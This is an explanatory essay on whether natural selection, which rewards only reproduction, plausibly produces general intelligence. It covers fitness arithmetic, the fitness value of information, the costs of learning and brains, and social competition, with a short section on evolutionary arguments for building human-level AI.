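# Does natural selection, with reproduction as its only criterion, plausibly produce general intelligence?

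## What does it mean to say that natural selection produced general intelligence as a sub-objective?

Natural selection is the spread of heritable variants that leave more surviving descendants than their rivals. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace published the idea in 1858, and it remains the standard explanation of how living things come to have parts that look designed, such as eyes, wings and the human brain. The brain seems an odd product of this process, because people use it to prove theorems and land spacecraft, while selection's only criterion is reproduction.

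A common explanation is that organisms compete and cooperate over limited resources, those that process information better get more, and enough of this pressure produces general intelligence as a means to having descendants. Whether this is plausible depends a lot on what its terms mean.

### Selection without an aim

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry retells one of Darwin's examples. Wolves with unusually long legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often. Their pups inherit the long legs, and over many generations long legs spread through the population. The selection pressure comes from scarce food and nesting sites, predators, disease and weather, without which any population, even one of slow-breeding elephants, would keep growing. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the logic to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect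 survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents. Philosophers have found exceptions, such as a population that meets all three conditions but stays the same because selection holds several variants in balance, but the conditions describe the ordinary case well enough.

Fitness is the expected number of descendants a variant leaves. A fit animal can still die young by bad luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry, most philosophers of biology treat fitness as a propensity to leave offspring, distinct from the number an organism actually leaves. Even the average number of offspring per year can be a misleading measure of fitness. If one organism has two offspring every year and another alternates between one and three, both average two, but over any two years the first line multiplies by four (2 × 2) and the second by three (1 × 3).

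Fitness also matters only in comparison with competitors. Suppose carriers of a new variant leave 2.02 surviving offspring on average, and the rest of the population leaves 2.00. Write p for the carriers' share of the population, w for their fitness and w̄ for the population's average fitness. In the simplest case, where offspring copy a single parent, the carriers' expected share in the next generation is p × w / w̄. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the standard recurrence. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers therefore grows by a factor of 2.02/2.00 = 1.01 every generation.

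If one individual in every 1,000 carries the variant, and carriers leave 1 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 1 to 999 and grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. Carriers make up half the population when 1.01ⁿ = 999, which gives n = ln 999 / ln 1.01, or about 694 generations. Most of that time passes while the variant is rare. It takes some 230 generations to reach 1 per cent and about 470 to reach 10 per cent, but only another 220 or so to go from one half to 90 per cent. The repeated 1 per cent difference in offspring is enough to spread the variant, without any comparison to a target or any foresight about where the population is going.

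This does not happen reliably, though. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated that a new mutation with a small advantage s, starting from a single copy in a population of constant size, has a chance of roughly 2s of escaping early extinction, as Smith and colleagues recount. With s = 0.01 the chance is 2 per cent, so about 49 in 50 such mutations disappear while they are still too rare for selection to have much effect. The calculation above assumes a large population and starts after this early period.

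### General intelligence

The usual reference for general intelligence is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which the AI researchers Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this among the definitions closest to a consensus. The wide range matters because, as Legg and Hutter explain in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an intelligent agent has to deal with possibilities it could not wholly anticipate, so coping with one fixed and known environment is not enough. In contrast, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976) that animals with a million neurons, such as bees, usually behave in quick and interesting ways but still follow set patterns.

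The definition sets no threshold, so general intelligence comes in degrees, and an argument that selection favours somewhat more of it does not automatically extend to the human level. The definition also leaves out limits on time and resources. Some rival definitions include them, an addition Legg and Hutter call "either superfluous, or wrong". That may be right for a definition, but the limits matter for an animal because its brain burns energy whether or not it is solving a problem, and this lowers its fitness, while good solutions raise it.

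### What a sub-objective is

A sub-objective is a capacity that spreads only because it serves the selection criterion, like fast running in the wolf example. To call general intelligence a sub-objective of natural selection is to claim that some of our ancestors left more descendants than their neighbours because they could achieve more kinds of goals in more kinds of circumstances.

The "because" matters there, since a trait can spread without helping organisms reproduce. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, and any population that acquires one acquires the other. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, uses this case to distinguish selection *for* a trait from mere selection *of* it. There is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to reproduce more. Pumping blood meets this condition, and the noise spreads as a by-product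 because it is tied to pumping. Genes produce by-products too, when one gene has two effects or when a neutral gene sits close to an advantageous one on a chromosome and is inherited with it.

Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, whom Sober's paper criticizes, objected that a mindless process cannot distinguish between two perfectly correlated traits, so there is no fact about which one it selected for. Sober replies that biologists can separate the traits by experiment. They can stop one animal's heart from pumping while it still thumps, muffle another's while it still pumps, and see which animal suffers. This reply seems right, because which trait keeps the animal alive is a fact about hearts that does not depend on any mind noticing it.

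The distinction makes the human ability to do mathematics and build rockets somewhat less puzzling. It is very unlikely that a talent for calculus helped anyone in the Stone Age have more surviving children, but it can still be a by-product of capacities that did help, such as planning a hunt or keeping track of who owed what to whom. This leaves open whether selection favored general intelligence itself or whether general intelligence was also a by-product of narrower skills.

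An organism's own goals are distinct from selection's criterion of reproduction. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus meets a lobster in a corked fishbowl. The octopus probes the bowl, retreats to its lair, then returns, wraps three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls. Judging by its behaviour, it is after the lobster. Its nervous system need not represent how many descendants it has, although the ability to get at lobsters may well have helped its ancestors leave more descendants.

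So evolution has an "objective" only figuratively. Goal language has been controversial in biology, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* entry lists four reasons given by the biologist Ernst Mayr: it can suggest a special life force, it can seem to make future outcomes cause present traits, it fits poorly with mechanistic explanation, and it attributes minds to things that have none. The shorthand is harmless as long as one can restate it without goals. "The objective of natural selection is reproduction" means that variants that reproduce more become more common, as in the calculation above. "Intelligence was a sub-objective" means that intelligence was among the causes of reproducing more.

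### The argument in steps

Biologists and AI researchers have each supplied parts of the argument from reproduction to general intelligence. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Resources are limited, so not every organism that could reproduce does.
2. Organisms that predict and control their surroundings better win a larger share of the resources, and leave more descendants.
3. Rivals and partners improve as well, so yesterday's advantage wears off.
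4. Cooperation brings in resources that no individual could get alone, but it requires memory (who helped, who cheated) and communication.
5. The range of problems therefore outgrows any stock of fixed responses, and flexible problem solving pays.
6. Each small improvement along the way pays for itself in offspring.
7. Given enough time, selection for reproduction yields general intelligence.

The premise of scarcity needs no defence, but the claim about prediction and control is true of only some ways of life. Moravec argued in *Robots That Rove* that intelligence seems to follow from mobility, since a mobile animal meets challenges and opportunities that a stationary one doesn't. Most molluscs are shellfish that stay put, and they have done without much intelligence. Bacteria and their single-celled relatives have no neurons, and Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial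 Intelligence?*, cite a figure of 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ for their number. Neither group has failed by the criterion of reproduction. Shulman and Bostrom also list drawbacks of better information processing: it can use more energy and slow maturation, and where life is short and dangerous, an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. The argument therefore applies only to lineages in which the benefits exceed these drawbacks.

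Biologists generally accept that rivals improve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes evolutionary interaction as an arms race, in which every strategy for reproducing more prompts a counter-strategy among competitors. But an arms race doesn't necessarily select for intelligence. Immune systems and parasites have been in one for a very long time, and Shulman and Bostrom count that contest among the kinds of selection that produce no gain in intelligence. Cooperation doesn't necessarily select for intelligence either. Ants cooperate on an enormous scale with about 250,000 neurons each. If any cooperation demands intelligence, it is presumably cooperation with partners who might cheat or who need to be told something new.

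The slow pace of selection gives some support to the case for flexibility. A fixed response that gives a one per cent advantage needs hundreds of generations to become common. If a rival can change its tactics within a season, no inherited response will spread in time, and an animal that works out a response during its own life has an advantage. But this shows only that some learning is useful. An animal might do just as well with a dozen special-purpose abilities, each for learning one kind of thing, and an ability that works across all kinds of problems is a large step beyond those.

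Natural selection has no foresight, so it favors a small improvement only if the improvement helps reproduction at the time. It cannot preserve a half-built faculty that hinders reproduction for a thousand generations just because the faculty will be useful later. Moravec wrote in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that natural intelligence evolved in small steps through a chain of viable organisms. Those organisms were certainly viable, because every one of our ancestors left descendants. But not every increment of intelligence need have been a net benefit at the time, since some may have spread by chance or as by-products of something else. If some steps could have happened only by luck, the conclusion that natural selection produces general intelligence would hold for Earth and perhaps nowhere else.

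### Possible, probable, reproducible

"Plausible" could therefore mean several things here, and it helps to keep three of them apart.

The weakest reading is that selection *can* produce general intelligence. Human beings show this, for anyone who accepts that they evolved. A chapter in *Life In The Universe*, a NASA volume, makes the same observation about intelligent life in general: our existence shows that it can evolve, and the critical question is how probable that is. The chapter adds that authors usually just give a number for this probability without stating their assumptions about evolution.

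A stronger claim is that selection *probably* produces general intelligence on a planet like Earth. In the scenario Shulman and Bostrom call "Non-hard Intelligence", a smooth path of improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and evolution follows it on most planets with life. In the opposite scenario, "Hard Intelligence", workable designs are so rare that evolution finds one on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Our existence alone can't show which scenario is true, because in either one, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence arose (an observation selection effect).

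Reproducibility is the claim that people who set up the right conditions could produce general intelligence again, by running an evolutionary process or by some other route. Shulman and Bostrom insist that this claim needs a separate premise about engineering. Either it or the claim about planets could be true while the other is false. Intelligence might be common on living planets and yet take more computation to evolve than anyone could supply. Or it might be rare in nature because the right conditions are rare, while engineers could create those conditions on purpose.

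### From evolution to machines

AI researchers took an interest in this question because of the reproducible sense. Moravec argued in 1976 that if a device is too difficult for our technology to build, we should not expect to find it in the living world either, and that if we do find it there, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly hard. He compared intelligence with flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible before people managed it. He thought the field mostly lacked computing power. He estimated that the machines of the day were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at tasks like seeing, thought electronics could close the gap in ten years, and suggested that machines would reach human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

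That did not happen. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, had objected before the essay was finished that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. The missed date does little to weaken the inference, since a proof that something can exist doesn't show when anyone will build it. Another weakness is that the inference treats whatever evolution found as something evolution could be relied on to find.

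The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the argument into premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and Chalmers measures intelligence wholly by behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries. Defeaters are things that would stop people from using a capacity they have, such as a disaster or a decision not to go ahead. The argument for the second premise is that evolution worked without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should in principle reach the same result much faster. Chalmers was still fairly cautious about dates. In 2010 he wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, and he put the chance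 of it before 2100 at over one half.

Chalmers does not say which method will get there. He sees artificial evolution and machine learning as candidates, and doubts that programmers will write such a system directly. The later hypothesis that "reward is enough" applies similar reasoning to the numerical signals that learning agents pursue, rather than to reproduction. Some critics doubt that "intelligence" names any single thing, but Chalmers thinks his wider argument about machines improving machines can avoid the word and rely on specific capacities such as programming ability.

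Chalmers answers the objection that evolution had help by adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Anyone who still objects must then say that evolution involved nonmechanical processes, supernatural intervention or extraordinary luck. Most scientists will readily rule out the supernatural. Luck is harder to rule out, because a long run of lucky accidents is still mechanical, and a species produced by one would find nothing miraculous in its past. Chalmers judges it plausible that no extraordinary luck was involved. Shulman and Bostrom accept that evolution produced human intelligence and ask whether the process was "non-hard", which we cannot infer from the existence of human beings.

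## When does processing information increase the number of offspring?

Better predictions increase the number of offspring only if they add more offspring than the organism gives up to build the equipment that makes them. A desert plant whose seeds could sense a coming drought would lose fewer of them in dry years, but it would have to build the sensors from material that could have gone into more seeds. Theoretical biologists have worked out fairly precisely how much a forecast increases the number of offspring. It is harder to determine how many offspring an animal gives up to have a brain, and the best evidence comes from fruit flies, guppies and a few lineages that lost brain tissue.

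### What a forecast is worth

In *The fitness value of information*, Bergstrom and Lachmann define the value of information as the greatest loss of fitness at which natural selection would still favor the ability to obtain it. They calculate this value for a population of annual organisms. Each year the environment is in one of two states, the same for every individual. Each individual must develop into one of two body types before the state becomes apparent, and only those whose type matches the state survive to reproduce.

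Suppose the two states are equally likely and every survivor leaves 4 offspring. A lineage whose members all develop into the same type does well until the first year of the other kind, then goes extinct. If a share x of the lineage develops into type 1 and the rest into type 2, the lineage multiplies by 4x in one kind of year and by 4(1 − x) in the other. Over two years, one of each kind, it multiplies by 16x(1 − x), which is largest at x = ½, where it equals 4. So without any information, a lineage does best by splitting evenly, which biologists call bet-hedging. It loses half its members every year and doubles each generation.

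The even split wins because a lineage's growth over many years is the product of its yearly growth factors, so a single zero ends the lineage however good the other years were. Over the long run, selection therefore favours the lineage with the highest average *logarithm* of yearly growth. With logarithms to base 2, growth is measured in bits, and one extra bit means one extra doubling per generation.

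With a perfect forecast, every organism develops into the right type and the lineage grows by a factor of 4, which is one bit more than before. This gain equals the Shannon entropy of a fair coin toss, and the gain equals the entropy for other probabilities too. If the two states have probabilities p₁ and p₂, and a matching individual leaves w₁ or w₂ offspring, the best split without a cue puts a share p₁ into type 1. Average log growth is then p₁ log(p₁w₁) + p₂ log(p₂w₂). With a perfect cue it is p₁ log w₁ + p₂ log w₂. The w's cancel in the difference, which is −p₁ log p₁ − p₂ log p₂, the entropy of the environment. In the coin-toss case, a perfect forecast would therefore still double the growth factor if each survivor left 400 offspring instead of 4.

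Real cues are sometimes wrong. Suppose the cue is right 90 per cent of the time and the whole lineage receives the same cue. If every member followed it, the lineage would die out the first time the cue was wrong. The best response is for 90 per cent of the lineage to develop as the cue indicates and 10 per cent to do the opposite. The lineage then multiplies by 3.6 in a year when the cue is right and by 0.4 when it is wrong. Over ten years in which the cue is wrong once, each founder has 3.6⁹ × 0.4, or about 40,600, descendants, against 2¹⁰ = 1,024 without the cue. The lineage grows by a factor of about 2.89 per generation, compared with 2 without the cue, a gain of 0.531 bits per generation.

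Information theory gives the same figure. A 90 per cent cue reduces uncertainty about the year from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, a reduction of 0.531 bits. This reduction is the cue's mutual information with the environment, and Bergstrom and Lachmann show that in this model any cue's fitness value equals its mutual information. Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010), in a later and longer paper also titled *The fitness value of information*, explain why with a simple example. With ten equally likely environments and no cue, a tenth of the population matches the environment by luck and survives. A 1-bit cue rules out half of the environments, so a fifth survives instead, and the population gains one doubling.

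If growing the organ that detects the cue reduces an organism's offspring by a share c, its lineage grows by a factor of (1 − c) × 2.89. The organ will spread only if this factor exceeds 2, which requires c to be below about 31 per cent. If c is 35 per cent, the organ will disappear, even though its owners predict the world better than their competitors.

### Errors that do not coincide

The calculation so far assumes that all individuals receive the same cue, so they are all wrong in the same years. This fits a cue like early rain, which falls on a whole valley, but most animals and cells sense their surroundings individually and make separate errors. Suppose each individual receives its own signal, which is right 90 per cent of the time. Then about 90 per cent of the lineage has the right body type every year, and the lineage multiplies by 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The gain over no cue is 0.848 bits,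 and selection would favour using the signal even if doing so reduced the number of offspring by up to 44 per cent. After ten years the lineage has about nine times as many members as one that relied on an equally accurate shared cue.

*The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (Rivoire and Leibler, 2010) proves the general version. When each individual senses for itself, the value of the information is at least the mutual information between an individual's signal and the environment, and at most the mutual information between the environment and the common source they all sense. In the example, the lower limit is 0.531 bits and the upper limit is 1 bit, because the common source is the true state of the year. Since individuals make errors independently, a few always misread the year and so are prepared for the other kind, which hedges the population's risk without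 a separate mechanism for doing so.

*Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* (Kobayashi and Sughiyama, 2019) extends the proof to cells that inherit their parent's state and switch between states over time. Kobayashi and Sughiyama attribute the extra fitness from individual sensing to selection, since cells that happen to read the environment correctly outgrow those that don't. The advantage holds only on average. When they simulated an environment that alternated between two nutrients, with occasional shortages, the population with a shared signal did better in some runs because of a lucky signal.

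Rivoire and Leibler also find that when private errors are rare enough, an individual does best to treat its signal as perfectly reliable, without weighing it against the odds of each kind of year. A population with such private cues can therefore get the best available result from members that compute hardly anything, whereas the best response to a shared cue amounts to a Bayesian calculation. This counts somewhat against the idea that selection for handling information must be selection for reasoning about it.

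Further improvements are also worth less. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) finds that each additional bit always increases growth, but by less than the one before. The private version of the example fully agrees with this. A private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time carries only 0.12 bits, yet it raises growth from 2 to 2.8. Going from 90 per cent to perfect accuracy takes another 0.47 bits and raises growth only from 3.6 to 4, so a sense organ that makes this improvement is favoured only if it otherwise reduces its owner's number of offspring by less than 10 per cent.

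### When mistakes are not fatal

Few environments kill every organism that guesses wrong. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues prove that when all individuals share a cue, milder penalties can only lower its value, so the cue is worth at most the mutual information between it and the environment. In their example, one body type leaves 5 offspring in wet years and 1 in dry years, and the other leaves 1 in wet years and 3 in dry years. If wet and dry years are equally likely, a lineage with the best mixture of the two types and no forecast grows by a factor of about 2.47, while a lineage with a perfect forecast grows by a factor of about 3.87. The forecast is therefore worth 0.65 bits, compared with 1 bit if mistakes were fatal.

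If nine years in ten are wet, the lineage does best if its members always develop into the wet type. A perfect forecast then helps only in the dry years, when it changes what the organism does. The forecast is worth 0.16 bits, so selection would eliminate a sensor that reduced the number of offspring by more than about 10 per cent. Information that doesn't change what an organism does has no value to it, however many bits it carries. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues give the example of the time of sunrise on Mars, which carries as many bits as the time of sunrise on Earth but matters to almost no species here.

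Organisms can also cope with change without sensing it. Some cells of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* switch spontaneously into a slow-growing state that survives antibiotics, apparently without detecting the drug, and later switch back. Random switching always leaves a few cells in the wrong state, but a sensor uses resources all the time and helps only when conditions change. Suppose two conditions alternate, and cells suited to the current condition outgrow unsuited ones by a factor of about 2.7 every hour. If each condition lasts 100 hours on average, and sensing cells respond at once, a sensor beats the best random switching only if it reduces the growth rate by less than about 5 per cent of the difference between suited and unsuited cells. If each condition lasts 1,000 hours, the limit is about 0.7 per cent.

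Even a few copies of a sensor may reduce how much some cells reproduce. *Subpopulations of sensorless bacteria drive fitness in fluctuating environments* reports that a diverse set of wild *E. coli* strains all respond to a change of nutrients with substantial delays, because some cells lack the relevant sensory system entirely. If a few copies did no harm, selection should have given every cell a few. According to the paper, the energy needed for so few copies is an unlikely explanation, and no known toxic molecule would account for any harm. A cell may also lack room to run all its sensory systems at once. Nobody has measured such harm here, so the evidence is indirect, but it is hard to see why the sensorless cells would otherwise persist.

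According to one theorem, information never lowers an organism's fitness if collecting it takes no resources. This is plausible, since the organism could always act as it would have without the information. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* accepts the theorem but argues that it settles little, because in practice collecting information always takes some resources.

### Learning against instinct

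A sensor responds to present conditions, while learning changes behaviour in response to past ones. Learning has the advantage over instinct when events change between generations but are regular within a generation, according to the behavioural ecologist David Stephens, whose 1991 argument is summarized in *On the Evolution of Learning* (Bergman and Feldman, 1994).

Let F be the chance that a fixed, inherited choice is right in a given generation, and let R be the chance that an animal's early experience correctly indicates what will be right later in its life. Suppose the number of offspring is proportional to the chance of choosing correctly, and learning reduces that number by a fraction c. Learning then produces more offspring than instinct when R(1 − c) is greater than F. If F is 50 per cent and R is 90 per cent, learning can reduce offspring by up to 44 per cent and still spread. If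 F is 95 per cent and R is still 90 per cent, instinct produces more offspring even when c is zero.

Change between generations favours learning because it lowers F. But change within a lifetime lowers R, since what the animal learned earlier no longer holds, and this favours instinct or guessing. Selection therefore disfavours learning both when the environment never changes and when it changes fast enough within a lifetime.

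Dunlap and Stephens (2016), in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, note that theorists have long regarded learning as an adaptation to environmental change. In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (2009), they tested which kinds of change matter. They let fruit flies sample two egg-laying media, one containing quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. The flies later chose where to lay their eggs, with the quinine gone, and the experimenters bred the next generation from eggs on the medium they had designated as the right one. They controlled F by changing how often the same medium was right from one generation to the next, and R by changing how often the quinine had pointed the flies towards the right medium. Over 30 generations in replicate populations, some patterns of change selected for learning and others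 against it, broadly as the theory predicted.

A follow-up, *Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (2014), ran for 40 generations and paired quinine with both colours and odours. In some populations only the odour reliably predicted quinine, and in others only the colour did. Flies whose ancestors could rely on odour became better at learning about odour and worse at learning about colour, and the reverse happened in the other populations. So selection improved learning in these experiments, but only about one kind of cue.

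The speed of learning matters too. *How intelligence can change the course of evolution* (Bennati, Aguilar and Helbing, 2017) simulates foragers in a world where two kinds of food alternate by season. Each forager inherits an aptitude between 0 and 1, and the better it is at finding one food, the worse it is at finding the other. Foragers that could not learn evolved into two groups of specialists, while those that could learn evolved intermediate aptitudes, from which they could adapt to either season.

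In the accompanying mathematical model, learning lets a forager shift its skill by up to δ in either direction from its inherited aptitude, but lowers its fitness by c × δ. δ is smaller when learning is slow compared with the length of a season. Suppose that both foods are equally common and that foraging success is the square of skill. A specialist that cannot learn then has a fitness of 0.5. A learner with δ = 0.5 and an inherited aptitude midway between the two foods can reach full skill at both, for a fitness of 1 − 0.5c, so learning increases fitness if c is below 1. If learning is so slow that δ is only 0.2, the best learner still leans towards one food. It inherits an aptitude of 0.8 for that food, so it can reach full skill there but only 0.4 at the other. Its fitness is 0.58 − 0.2c, so learning increases fitness only if c is below 0.4. Raising δ above 0.5 lowers fitness because it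 brings in no more food. The model is deliberately simple, but in it the best amount of flexibility depends on how fast the world changes.

### What learning and brains cost

All of these calculations need a value for the disadvantage of processing information, and experiments have supplied some. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, bred flies for 51 generations, favouring those that remembered which medium had contained quinine several hours earlier. From about generation 15, the flies were markedly better at avoiding that medium. They had evolved faster learning and better memory, and the improvement carried over to media that were new to them.

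Flies can evolve better learning quickly, but it seems to have disadvantages that may explain why they hadn't done so already. In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), Mery and Kawecki found that larvae from populations selected for learning did worse than larvae from unselected populations when raised with competitors on scarce food. The larvae had no quinine to remember, so the ability itself seems to have put them at a disadvantage, whether or not they used it. In *Learning ability and longevity* (2008), Burger, Kolss and colleagues found that flies selected for learning had lives about 15 per cent shorter than unselected flies, and that flies selected for long life were almost 40 per cent worse at learning when young. The trade-off appeared in both directions and in replicate populations, so it is unlikely to be an accident of which genes the first flies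 carried.

Like learning in flies, a larger brain in guppies has drawbacks. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs and Benefits of Evolving a Larger Brain*, bred guppies for larger or smaller brains relative to their bodies. After two generations, the two groups differed in relative brain size by about 9 per cent. Large-brained females did better on a test of learning to distinguish between different numbers of objects. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts, by about 20 per cent in males and 8 per cent in females, and produced about 19 per cent fewer offspring in their first brood.

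In the model with two body types, about 0.3 bits of useful information per generation makes up for a 19 per cent loss of offspring, so a larger brain could easily offset a loss of that size. Whether it did would depend on where the guppies lived. Laboratory tanks have plenty of food and no predators, so guppies kept there suffer most of the disadvantages of a larger brain and get little of the benefit. When Kotrschal and other colleagues later put such fish into artificial streams with a predator, the large-brained females survived better than the small-brained ones, though the males did not.

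The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. An animal's brain uses energy that could otherwise go towards producing offspring, whereas an AI model's developer pays for its computation.

### Short and dangerous lives

Shulman and Bostrom list the risk of an early death among the drawbacks, and a simple case lets us calculate how much it reduces the benefit of learning. In this case, an animal makes one important choice a day, and its number of offspring is proportional to the number of right choices it makes in its lifetime. An animal that relies on instinct gets half of its choices right. An animal that learns also gets half right for its first ten days, and 90 per cent right after that.

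If the risk of dying is 1 per cent a day, about 90 per cent of the days such animals live fall after the tenth, since 0.99¹⁰ is roughly 0.90. The learner is then right 86 per cent of the time on average, and selection would favour the ability if its drawbacks reduced offspring by no more than 42 per cent. If the risk is 10 per cent a day, only about 35 per cent of the days fall after the tenth. The learner is then right 64 per cent of the time on average, and the limit drops to 22 per cent. A brain whose drawbacks reduce offspring by 30 per cent would therefore spread among the safer animals and disappear among the others, although it works equally well in both. Slow maturation is a further disadvantage, because an animal that spends longer growing its brain is more likely to die before it breeds.

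However, the danger an animal faces depends partly on its brain. If large-brained guppies escape predators more often, they live longer, which gives the brain more time to make up for the resources it uses. Some lineages could therefore evolve long lives and large brains while others keep short lives and small brains, with both reproducing well enough. A large brain would also be hard to evolve from some starting points, since the first small increase might not lengthen life enough to make up for the extra resources it requires.

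### Brains that shrank

If brains use this much energy, some lineages should have lost brain tissue when it no longer increased their number of offspring, and several have. *Myotragus*, an extinct relative of goats, lived on Majorca for several million years with limited food and no large predators. *Reduction of Brain and Sense Organs in the Fossil Insular Bovid Myotragus* (Köhler and Moyà-Solà, 2004) reports that its brain was about half the size of those of living relatives with similar body weight, and that its eyes had also shrunk. With no large predators to escape, *Myotragus* could use the energy for other things.

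The Mexican cavefish has surface relatives with working eyes, so biologists can estimate how much energy it saves by being blind. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015), in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, estimated that eyes and the brain tissue that serves them account for about 15 per cent of resting metabolism in a one-gram surface fish, and about 5 per cent in a larger one. In a dark cave with little food, eyes would use that energy without benefiting the fish, so selection would favour fish that saved it. Energy may not be the only reason cavefish lost their eyes, since mutations that damage an unused organ can also accumulate by chance.

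Brains can also shrink in animals that aren't confined to an island or a cave. In *Bigger is not always better*, Safi, Seid and Dechmann (2005) compared living bat species and inferred that brains had shrunk in some lineages and grown in others. Shrinkage was associated with fast flight in open spaces, where a heavy head is a burden and there are fewer obstacles to avoid. The inference relies on ancestral brain sizes estimated from living species, so it is weaker evidence than the *Myotragus* fossils.

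Selection therefore favours some information processing very widely, even in bacteria, but it does not generally favour more. It enlarges brains when the extra predictions add more offspring than the extra tissue takes away, and shrinks them when this is no longer true. Brains could keep growing over millions of years, as our ancestors' did, only if each enlargement helped solve problems in ways that further increased the number of offspring. A drought or a cold winter may not provide that further benefit once an animal has learned to deal with it.

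## Do rivals and partners demand more intelligence than the physical environment?

Rivals and partners respond to an animal's behavior, while weather and terrain do not. Winters don't become harsher because squirrels have learned to store nuts, and an animal that has mastered its physical environment gains little there from a still larger brain. But if wolves learn to ambush deer at a river, deer that drink elsewhere leave more descendants, and the wolves need a new method. Many biologists have argued that such problems, especially those that members of one species create for each other, made some brains grow so large. Simulations show that this could happen, but comparisons between species support food as the explanation at least as often as social life.

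### Problems that adapt

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, use the board game Go to explain how a rival differs from a physical environment. Someone who plays alone on the 19 × 19 board, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones, does best by placing stones all along the edge, and after discovering this has nothing left to learn. When a second player places white stones in between, the task becomes a game that has occupied people for thousands of years.

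Leibo and colleagues use the word *autocurriculum* for a sequence of new problems that agents create for one another as they adapt. The agents can be animals that learn or species that evolve. Suppose wolves ambush deer at the river because this brings in the most food. Once the deer drink elsewhere, another method brings in more. The wolves then shift towards whatever now works best, and find methods they would never have tried while the ambush still worked. This gives the deer a new problem. Neither side needs curiosity or foresight, so natural selection can drive the process. How hard the problems become depends on the other agents, and Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, point out that doing well among dull agents may take quite different abilities from doing well among humans.

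An autocurriculum can also repeat the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that mostly plays rock favours paper, then scissors, then rock again. The players keep adapting but never need an ability they lacked at the start. This can happen in more complex games too if players forget how to beat old tactics. A new generation may beat its parents' tactics but lose to its grandparents', which then come back. Programmers who train game-playing software against copies of itself usually try to prevent this by making it play many older versions as well as the latest one.

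So the sequence progresses only if the players can keep finding new strategies and something preserves the old solutions. Genes preserve them rather badly, because lineages tend to lose abilities that no longer help, as cavefish lost their eyes. Leibo and colleagues accept that autocurricula occur throughout the animal kingdom, so autocurricula alone can't explain why humans are unusual. They suggest that the difference is humans' exceptionally long cultural memory. People copy useful inventions, the inventions support a larger population, and a larger population has more competitors to outdo and is less likely to lose a craft when one expert dies. They cite literature in support of this hypothesis about human history but offer no new test of it.

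### Rivals

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey made the best-known case for competition in a 1976 essay, *The social function of intellect*. In Leibo and colleagues' summary of this line of thought, human intelligence evolved mainly because people needed to manipulate other members of their group to rise in its dominance hierarchy. As group members became cleverer, manipulating them required more intelligence, until anatomy prevented the brain from growing further. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten later called this kind of intelligence "Machiavellian".

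Members of an animal's own species are unusual opponents because a variant that helps its carriers outwit their neighbours spreads until the neighbours carry it too, and the advantage disappears. This can sustain selection for intelligence for a long time, but every animal ends up with a brain that needs more energy, without getting a larger share of the food.

Scarcity makes such a race more intense and also harder to sustain. Suppose two animals compete for a daily supply of food. Each needs 35 units to stay alive and turns whatever is left into offspring. One has a larger brain, which uses 10 more units a day but helps it get 60 per cent of the food. If the supply is 200 units, the larger-brained animal has 75 units left and the other has 45. At 100 units, they have 15 and 5 left, so the larger-brained animal's surplus is now three times its rival's, up from less than twice. At 80 units,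 the smaller-brained animal starves and its rival survives.

Now suppose the larger brain uses 20 more units instead of 10. When there are 200 units of food to share, its owner still does better, with 65 units left against 45. With 100 units, each animal has 5 left, and with 90 the larger-brained one starves while the other lives. Scarcity therefore favours the larger brain only if the brain raises its owner's share of the food by a greater percentage than it raises its owner's needs. The larger-brained animal's share is 50 per cent larger than its rival's in both cases, but its needs are 29 per cent higher in the first case and 57 per cent higher in the second.

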